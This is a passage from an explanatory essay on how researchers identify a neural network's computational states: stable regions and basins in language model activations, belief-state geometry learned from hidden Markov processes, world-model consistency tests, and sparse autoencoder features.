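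One of his examples has eight states in two blocks of four, and the system moves at random among the states of whichever block it starts in. The effective information is 1 bit both before and after we merge each block into a single state, so there is no emergence under the old theory. One version of the new score divides the effective information by the maximum possible for that number of states, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two. Merging raises this score from 1/3 to 1 because the maximum falls, although the merged description gives us no more information about the future. The score is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but someone who wants to keep every difference that affects the future has no reason to maximise it.

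Hoel also no longer assumes that a system has one best grain. The new theory describes a system by a set of scales, each of which can add something to its causal workings. Hoel says we can still use the score to choose a single scale if we need one.

Eberhardt and Lee suggest first choosing how finely to describe the effects, and using that to decide how finely to describe the causes. To predict exactly where a football will cross the goal line, we need a precise description of the kick. A goalkeeper who only wants to know whether to dive left or right can use a much coarser description, in which all the kicks in a class send the ball to the same side. This is future-equivalence with a coarse readout. It avoids the uniform distribution and gives proper equivalence classes, but we have to choose the readout. Where small differences remain even with a coarse readout, Eberhardt and Lee would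 merge states whose effects are very similar, which again requires a tolerance.

### Plateaus in language models

A tolerance would cause no trouble if a network's states formed well-separated clusters. If states in the same cluster were within 0.05 of one another, and states in different clusters were much further apart, we could draw the boundaries in the gaps. Researchers have looked for such gaps by gradually changing a language model's activations and measuring when the output changes.

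Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produced at the last token after the first layer, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved.

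In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one continued with "very" and the other with "in". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts *stable regions*. They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and found that the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

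These stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a network's arithmetic stays the same. Hundreds or thousands of gates switched between positive and negative while the output crossed a single boundary. Classifying states by which gates are on would therefore create many distinctions that hardly affect the output. However, the experiment measured only the final activation at one position, which determines the next token, so two activations in the same stable region could still lead to different text later.

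Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the edge of a plateau is closer in some directions than in others. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction until the activation at the second-to-last layer had changed by a set amount. Some of the directions represented concepts such as gender or wealth, and they found these directions by comparing matched prompts ("He ran home" and "She ran home").

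The plateau ended sooner along a concept direction than along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise this with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model is no more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them. They found about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. By their formula, an exponent of 2.3 means that if two directions are equally sensitive, a perturbation along an equal mixture of them has to go only about 5% further to leave the plateau than one along either alone, so the difference is consistent but small.

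Their first attempt also shows how hard it is to choose a tolerance. They began with one threshold for all directions, but the most sensitive directions produced up to about 70 times the response of the least sensitive, measured by KL divergence. They had to set a separate threshold for each pair of directions because the least sensitive never reached the shared threshold, while the most sensitive crossed it after a tiny rotation. They also measured near the end of the network because earlier work had found that plateaus are clearer when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

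Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how the layers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters transform the space between activations. They moved along a circle through two activations from real text and found that the output of the next few layers changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between. Each activation therefore lay in its own *basin*, a region that the layers compress, while they stretch the space between basins. Artificial activations with the same average statistics usually shared a single basin. The height of the barrier between two activations alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

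Some basins match differences that a person would recognise. When Finlayson and colleagues moved activations in Llama along a direction from English to Chinese, they found two basins, one where the model's most probable next token was in English and one where it was in Chinese. They then improved activation steering by adjusting the strength for each activation so that it landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text, this raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% with the best fixed strength to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but it comes from an intervention, so it is evidence that the basins affect what the model does.

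The basins still don't give a single list of computational states, because the number of classes we find depends on which direction we look in. Along the direction between English and Chinese, one basin covers the English side, but a circle through two activations from English text can show a separate basin for each. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complex picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts.

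Janiak and colleagues had already seen a difference of this kind. In the smallest Qwen2 model, they compared "a cloud of mist" with "a cloud of dust" after the same opening words. The output changed at a nearly steady rate between the two, with no jump to mark a boundary. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike, and they suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. Where the output changes steadily, a number for how far the state lies between the two prompts describes it better than any class.

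## Predictive states inside trained networks

So far we have looked for a network's states by changing its activations and watching its output. We can also start from the training data. If we know the process that generated the data, we can work out which histories have different futures and then check whether the network represents those histories differently.

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints two new random bits, then a third bit that is their "exclusive or". The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but without it a predictor can do no better than chance on the third. For example, if the second bit is 1, the third is 1 when the first was 0, and 0 when the first was 1. To predict well over a whole sequence, a predictor must therefore distinguish some histories that give the same probabilities for the next token.

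A network with a single memory that it overwrites at every token would have to store the difference there. A transformer can instead attend to the first bit again when it predicts the third. So the argument shows that the information must be available, but not where or in what form the network keeps it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks in which different intermediate states lead to the same answer. We could merge those states without changing the answer, but we can't infer from this how a trained network represents them.

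We therefore have to distinguish three claims: the data process has certain states, the network carries information about them, and the network's later computation depends on this information. We can derive the states from the rules of the process and test the second claim by reading the network's activations, but testing the third usually requires an intervention.

### Updating a belief state

Most of these experiments use data from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure which hidden state the machine is in. Their belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

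In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on two such processes, the "exclusive or" machine and one called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3, and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

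Multiplying these numbers gives a matrix T(x) for each token x. Its entries are the probabilities that a machine in one state emits x and ends up in another. For token A they are:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From state 1** | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| **From state 2** | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| **From state 3** | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the new one after token x:

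η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Before any tokens arrive, the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, each entry of ηT(A) is a third of the matching column total in T(A), so ηT(A) = (0.85, 0.075, 0.075)/3. The entries sum to 1/3, which is the probability of seeing an A. Dividing by that probability gives the new belief state, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

A second A would raise the probability of state 1 to about 0.975. If B came second instead, the belief state would be about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The order matters, because B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

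Two belief states are future-equivalent if they give every possible string of later tokens the same probability. For the string x₁x₂…xₙ, that probability is the sum of the entries of

ηT(x₁)T(x₂)…T(xₙ).

Different belief states can pass this test if the generator has redundant hidden states. For example, we could replace state 1 of Mess3 with two copies that behave identically. If a belief state gave these copies probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, swapping the two probabilities would produce a different belief state that predicts the same future, so both would correspond to the same causal state. To avoid such duplicates, Shai and colleagues define the expected geometry using a minimal generator.

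The definition of causal states also assumes an endless history, but a real observer starts with none. The "exclusive or" machine has five hidden states, and an observer who starts with no information can pass through 36 belief states. Most of them occur only while the observer is working out where each group of three bits begins. After that, the observer is always certain of the hidden state, so only five belief states recur, and these correspond to the causal states. With Mess3, the observer never becomes certain, and the number of belief states keeps growing as the history gets longer.

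### A fractal in the residual stream

A Mess3 belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token moves every point in the triangle to a new point. The belief states possible after n tokens therefore form three smaller, distorted copies of those possible after n − 1 tokens, one for each possible last token. Repeating this produces a fractal, which we can calculate before training any network.

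Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers in its residual stream on Mess3 sequences of up to ten tokens. For every possible input they calculated the exact belief state b and recorded the activation vector a. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constant vector c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. The points Wa + c formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 from its correct position.

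They also checked that the regression wasn't creating the pattern. The fractal emerged gradually during training and was still visible when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

This is good evidence that the network carries information about the belief state, but in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly. If the current probability of state 1 is p, the probability that the next token is A is about 0.114 + 0.659p, and the same formula holds for the other two states and their tokens. A network that computed only the next-token probabilities would therefore carry the same information.

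The "exclusive or" machine is a better test because many of its belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The regression couldn't recover the geometry from any single layer, but it succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered points closely followed distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Differences in next-token probabilities explained much less, with an R² of 0.31.

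Shai and colleagues had expected the final layer to lose some of these distinctions, since its output is used only to predict the next token. Later positions in a transformer never use that layer's final vector, so losing a distinction there does not make later predictions worse.

But a regression on the joined layers combines activations from different depths, which the network itself may not do, because each component of a transformer reads the residual stream at only one depth. Shai and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the network uses the belief states to perform Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-designed transformer that solves the "exclusive or" task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the geometry they found, even though training produced it.

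### What attention does to Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates the belief state one token at a time, and the effect of each token depends on the belief state before it. An attention head instead adds contributions from all earlier positions at once. In the first layer, what a position contributes depends on its own token and position, not on the tokens around it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the belief state that such a sum could produce. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and adds a separate correction for each token:

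r = π + Σₛ [P(present hidden state | token at position s) − π]

A noisier version of Mess3 stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the matching token with probability 0.6. For this version, the table compares the exact probability of state 1 with the sum of separate corrections.

| Tokens so far | Exact probability of state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
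| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum is too high because it counts each A as new evidence, even when earlier As have already made state 1 likely. With the first version of Mess3, whose tokens are more informative, the sum after two As would be about 1.29, which is too large to be a probability.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this kind of sum in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After the attention step, the activations formed the fractal that the sum predicts, which differs from the one that Bayes' rule predicts. The layer's MLP step then bent it into nearly the correct shape. The fit to the formula was close when the machine emitted the matching token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and got worse outside that range.

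The theory also predicts how much attention a token should receive. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. In the noisier version x is 0.15, so each step leaves 55% of the correction. The trained network's attention weights fell at about that rate.

If x is more than 1/3, the factor is negative. With x = 0.5, for example, the machine never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in state 1 one step ago counts against state 1 now. Attention weights can't be negative. Networks with a single head learned a distorted geometry and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads avoided this problem because the heads pushed the activations in opposite directions.

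These results explain how the network builds up its information about the belief state, which a regression alone can't do. The evidence comes from the trained weights and from comparing networks with different numbers of attention heads. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't change a belief state inside a network and check whether its predictions changed to match.

### Reading a belief state and changing it

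A small transformer trained on a single process can store that process's rules in its weights. A pretrained language model prompted with output from an unfamiliar process has to infer both the rules and the current belief state from the prompt.

According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Balcells and colleagues gave open language models streams of tokens from hidden Markov models that the language models had never seen, in *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context* (2026). The belief-state geometry reportedly appeared in the residual stream, including parts that don't affect the next token, and interventions showed that the language models used it. These findings would support the claims that language models carry information about belief states and that later computation depends on it.

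Dai, Gao and colleagues tested the two claims separately in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). They used a linear probe, a regression like the one above, to read the belief state from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B. When the probe could use enough directions in activation space, it was nearly perfect from the second of the model's 28 layers onwards.

They then took pairs of token sequences whose belief states favoured different hidden states. While the model processed one sequence, they changed its activation at the last token to match the other. The changes ranged from replacing the whole activation vector to making only the smallest change that would make the probe read the other belief state. In later layers, both of these moved the model's prediction towards the one that the new belief state implied.

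For a process that changed slowly and emitted noisy tokens, the probe could read the belief state in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector there failed. The model's prediction didn't depend on that copy of the belief state, probably because the later layers rebuilt their estimate from the earlier tokens, which the intervention had left alone.

Throughout another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe could also read the belief state, but no intervention produced the expected prediction. But Dai and colleagues scored the interventions against the ideal prediction, not against what the model itself would have predicted from the other sequence. OLMo-2-1B was poor at the task, so even a complete replacement could have produced only the model's own poor prediction. The result therefore shows that a model can carry accurate information about a belief state and still predict badly.

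The simplest alternative to tracking a belief state is to predict from the last token alone. The probe could also recover this prediction, both in the slow, noisy process and in a process where the last token nearly reveals the hidden state. But changing it affected the model's output only in the second process. Changing an estimate based on the last few tokens had the strongest effect overall, and Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the belief state from a limited window of recent tokens. Such an approximation can still fit the exact belief state well, because old tokens usually matter little.

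### Beliefs on a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case of uncertainty about two continuous quantities. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution.

The draws are independent, so someone who knew the mean and standard deviation could ignore the earlier numbers. For that person, the process would have a single causal state. The model has to estimate both quantities from the list, so different lists lead to different predictions. The states we should look for therefore depend on whether we define the data process as this one distribution or as the whole range of distributions the numbers might have come from.

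In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai studied a similar case, in which the training data come from a mixture of sources. Using linear regression on a transformer's residual stream, they recovered one cone for each source. Each cone grew or shrank with the evidence for its source.

Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations traced a smooth curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. A probe trained on one stretch of the curve became less accurate further along it, so no single direction in activation space represented the mean.

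They also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly. Its predicted spread became much wider and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

To test the effect of the curve, they moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for 700. Moving in a straight line centred the predictions on 500 but made them far too spread out, because the midpoint of the line isn't on the curve. Moving along the curve also raised the mean to about 500, but kept the standard deviation close to 100.

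This intervention shows that the model's output depends on where its activation lies on the curve. It is weaker evidence about later computation, because the only step after the last layer turns activations into probabilities.

All these experiments use artificial processes, and nobody can write down the hidden states of ordinary English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes hiding a variable with eight known states in text that otherwise looks natural, then checking whether the model tracks it.

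### What further training does to a belief state

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further to give answers they prefer. This further training may reward only some of the distinctions the model needed to predict text. Li and colleagues asked what happens to the distinctions it doesn't reward.

They built processes whose hidden state consists of a task variable, which determines which tokens count as correct answers, and a nuisance variable, which affects what comes next but not which answers are correct. Several tokens can be equally correct, and before further training, the model's preference among them depends on the nuisance variable.

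They tested each network with pairs of histories that were identical except in what they revealed about the nuisance variable. If swapping one history for the other changed the network's choice of answer, the choice depended on the nuisance variable. They also measured how well a probe could read the nuisance information and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for. This let them distinguish three outcomes:

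- **Erased:** a probe can no longer read the information.
- **Rerouted:** a probe can still read the information, but the network's choice no longer depends on it.
- **Rescaled:** a probe can read the information and the choice depends on it, but it accounts for less of the variation in the activations.

Which outcome occurred depended strongly on whether training included an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. With an anchor, the best possible policy is

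π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) exp(q(h, a)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, q is the expected reward for answer a after history h, and β is the strength of the anchor. If two answers have the same expected reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so training leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, if the original model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the trained model should still prefer the first by three to one. If that preference came from the nuisance variable, it will still depend on it.

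Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers, has no such protection. If whoever wrote the examples ignored the nuisance variable when choosing among correct answers, the model will learn to ignore it too. The table compares two small transformers that earned the same reward, with all values relative to the original network.

| Further training | Nuisance information a probe could read | Effect on the choice of answer | Share of activation variance |
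|---|---|---|---|
| With an anchor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The first column covers only the nuisance information, which doesn't affect the next token. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe could still read the information that does affect the next token at 0.98 of its original level. So the network still carried most of that information, although its choice of answer barely depended on it anymore.

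Li and colleagues erased information only when they trained for ten times as long while steadily shrinking the network's weights. Under supervised fine-tuning, this left about 1% or less of the information that doesn't affect the next token. With an anchor, 64% of it remained.

They also show that the share of variance is a poor guide to the other two measures. A researcher can shrink the activations along some directions and enlarge the weights applied to them by the same factor without changing what the network does. In 172 of their training runs, the share of variance due to nuisance information fell below a tenth of its original level, but in 153 of these a probe could still recover at least 90% of that information.

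In three pairs of Qwen models, probes could read the belief state about equally well before and after further training. The R² changed by at most 0.05, even though the activations in the later layers had become concentrated in fewer directions. This is evidence only that the models still carried the information. Li and colleagues tested its effect on behaviour separately, by training two Qwen models to choose letters from the correct class. The models' preferences among equally correct letters returned to those of the original model with an anchor, but became ten to twenty times as strong without one.

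Li and colleagues treat two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same choice of answer, and call the resulting grouping the model's *causal quotient*. It is coarser than our quotient because it depends only on the present choice. Suppose the task and nuisance variables are both bits, and the next token is their exclusive or. Consider two belief states in which the task bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the nuisance bit is certainly 0 in the first and certainly 1 in the second. The expected rewards are now the same in both, but if the next token is 0, the task bit must be 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Merging these belief states would leave no definite successor, as with the lamp's two dark states. Li and colleagues also define a finer grouping based on the expected rewards after every possible continuation, which is future-equivalence with reward as the readout.

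### Different routes to the same place

We can also test a network's states without looking inside it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives two tests of a model's behaviour from the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

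A model can do well on a test of its next-token predictions without tracking the underlying state. Suppose players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and can use any column that isn't full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 carries no information about the board, but every move it predicts is legal in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true state is the current intersection and the destination. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and others from random walks.

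| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with random street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe nearly always recovered the taxi's location, so the models carried this information. But they often allowed different continuations after two routes that had the same destination and had reached the same intersection. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, yet it treated half of the pairs of equivalent histories differently.

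The compression test is strict. It counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after only one of them. Probabilities of 0.011 and 0.009 for the same turn would therefore count as a difference. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and other rules for accepting a turn, but each still involves choosing how finely to distinguish the model's predictions.

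The states of the street map may also differ from those of the training data. A model trained only on shortest routes would tend to give low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. Its low distinction score might therefore reflect what it learned about shortest routes rather than a failure to learn which route it was on. This can't explain the random-walk model's compression score, because that model's training data contained many different routes to the same place.

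The models' failures had practical effects. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns made by the model trained on shortest routes with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes when they replaced half of its turns.

Two models of the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. When two openings led to the same board, a model trained on championship games usually failed to treat them alike, while a model trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests. Earlier tests, which checked whether the models' moves were legal and used probes to read the board, had shown little difference between the two models.

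They also gave language models puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it allowed the same further clues only 21% of the time. The eight models scored between 8% and 53% on this second test.

Researchers have since tried to raise these scores by changing how they train models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. On Manhattan taxi rides, the transformer gave identical continuations for 71% of pairs of equivalent routes, the highest score of the four training methods compared.

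*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several tokens ahead. The further ahead the models had to predict, the more alike their activations became for different routes to the same position with the same goal. This is only indirect evidence that the network treats the routes alike, because distance between activation vectors is a poor guide to computational state.

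*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looked inside models that failed the compression test. The test's continuations often produced rides unlike any in the training data, and longer continuations led to more illegal moves and lower scores. On these rides, the models updated their internal record of the taxi's position only weakly, and noise then interfered with it. When the researchers corrected the position inside a model, the model recovered. So a model can have an internal variable for the state two histories share, and use it in later computation, but still fail to treat those histories alike because the variable's value may be wrong.

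## How interpretability picks out features

The researchers who corrected a taxi's position inside a model changed one part of the model's state and left the rest alone. They could do this only because they had already divided the state into the position and everything else. Future-equivalence doesn't give us such a division, because it sorts whole states into classes that have no parts.

### Two ways to split four states

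Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b, and each of the four combinations leads to a different future. The quotient then has four states. We can describe them equally well by a and b or by a and c, where c is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise.

| State | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of the three columns identify the state. The classes and the transitions between them are the same whichever pair we use, so the quotient gives no reason to prefer one description over another. The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of states. There are 840 ways to describe eight states with three bits, even if we ignore the order of the variables and which value of each is labelled 0 or 1.

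The choice matters when we change one variable at a time. Suppose the network is in state 1 and we set a to 1 while holding the other variable fixed. If the other variable is b, the network ends up in state 3. If it is c, the network ends up in state 4, which has a different future from state 3. So two researchers could agree about every whole state and still disagree about what changing a does.

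We could break the tie by looking at which later parts of the network depend on which differences. Suppose one attention head's output depends only on a, and another's only on b. If we take the first head's output as the readout, state 1 merges with state 2, and state 3 with state 4, which leaves the variable a. The second head gives us b in the same way. This still relies on causal role, since it applies future-equivalence once for each later component. But if a third head depends only on c, we get all three variables and the tie returns. If a single component depends on the whole state, this method doesn't divide the state into variables.

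Another option is to choose sparse variables, meaning ones that are usually 0. Suppose the network is in state 1 for 90% of the tokens in some collection of text, in states 2 and 3 for 4% each, and in state 4 for 2%. An average of 0.12 variables are then active per token if we use a and b, and 0.14 if we use a and c, so a and b are sparser. In a second collection, states 2 and 3 might account for 1% each and state 4 for 8%. The averages would then be 0.18 for a and b and 0.11 for a and c, so a and c would be sparser even though the network is the same.

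We could also choose the simplest description, but that depends on what we count as simple. If the activations for the four states lie at the corners of a square, one straight line can separate a = 0 from a = 1 and another can do the same for b, but no straight line can do it for c. If they lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, a plane can separate the two values of any of the three variables. Choosing variables that are linear in the activations also assumes something about how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether networks use single neurons, linear subspaces or non-linear ones.

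### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To train a linear probe, such as those that recovered belief states, a researcher first chooses a variable and labels examples with its values. Training then finds a direction w and a constant k for which w · h + k predicts the label from the activation vector h. If the four states form a tetrahedron, probes for a, b and c will all succeed. Their success shows that the activations contain this information, but not which variables the network's later layers use.

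Probes can't find variables that nobody has thought of. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model that had to pass 32 features, each absent 95% of the time, through a layer of eight numbers. The trained model represented 22 of the features well and dropped the 10 least important.

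Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate such features without labels. An SAE is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, …, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from them:

f(h) = σ(Wh + c)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h)dᵢ

The function σ sets negative values to 0, so each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise the average of

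‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises errors in reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token.

For the model Gemma-2-2B, a typical dictionary has 73,728 directions for an activation vector of 2,304 numbers. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

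This objective does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. In the earlier network whose output depends only on x₁ + x₂, adding a multiple of (1, −1) to the activations does not change the output. Suppose that, in the training data, the activations have a variance of 100 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1). If the dictionary has room for only one of these directions, keeping (1, −1) leaves an average squared error of 1, while keeping (1, 1) leaves 100. The standard objective would therefore keep (1, −1), even though only (1, 1) affects the output.

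### Training on what later layers do

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the objective to address this problem. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model and compared the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y. Their end-to-end SAEs minimise

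KL(ŷ, y) + a penalty on active features,

while the model's own weights stay fixed. The first term compares the effects of two states, averaged over ordinary text. An end-to-end SAE loses nothing by ignoring a direction like (1, −1).

The table compares three SAEs trained at the same layer of GPT-2 small. The last column shows how much the model's next-token loss, normally 3.139, rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer's original activations.

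| Objective | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed more than twice as many active features as the end-to-end one to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Many of its features must therefore have described differences that hardly affected the output.

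When the reconstruction from an end-to-end SAE replaced the original activations, the network's output was similar, but activations in all the later layers were much further from the original ones than with a standard SAE. The network may have been computing its output in a different way. Braun and colleagues therefore trained the SAE in the last row to match the activations of later layers too, which kept the computation much closer to the original. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for a standard SAE.

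A transcoder uses sparse features of an MLP's input to predict that MLP's output rather than to rebuild the input, so its features reflect one step of downstream effect. It can ignore any difference in the input that the MLP ignores, even if later layers read that difference from the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used transcoders to simplify their analysis of how GPT-2 compares the sizes of numbers.

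Researchers can also train features on another objective and check their effects afterwards. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures how much the output probabilities change when the model has to use the sparse features, and how much more they change when the most active features are set to zero.

Training on effects still doesn't determine how to divide a state into features. If the four states of the two-bit network lie at the corners of a square, a dictionary with one feature for a and one for b can reconstruct them perfectly, and so can a dictionary with a separate feature for each whole state. Both preserve every later output, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them during training. Braun and colleagues found that purely end-to-end features were not robust to a change of random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting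 weights.

### Are these the network's own units?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 small, then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the SAE with 768.

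Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are often combinations of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation vector. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Across the dictionary, such parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

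Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary could use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer of its features are active at once. But its nine features are just the nine whole states, so with enough features, the penalty can remove the division into colour and shape that we wanted it to produce.

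SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half of their features, which we might not expect if the network had one natural set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in another. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction). Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160m, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so the fact that a feature is easy to interpret doesn't show that another training run would find it.

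Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely the unstable features were active.

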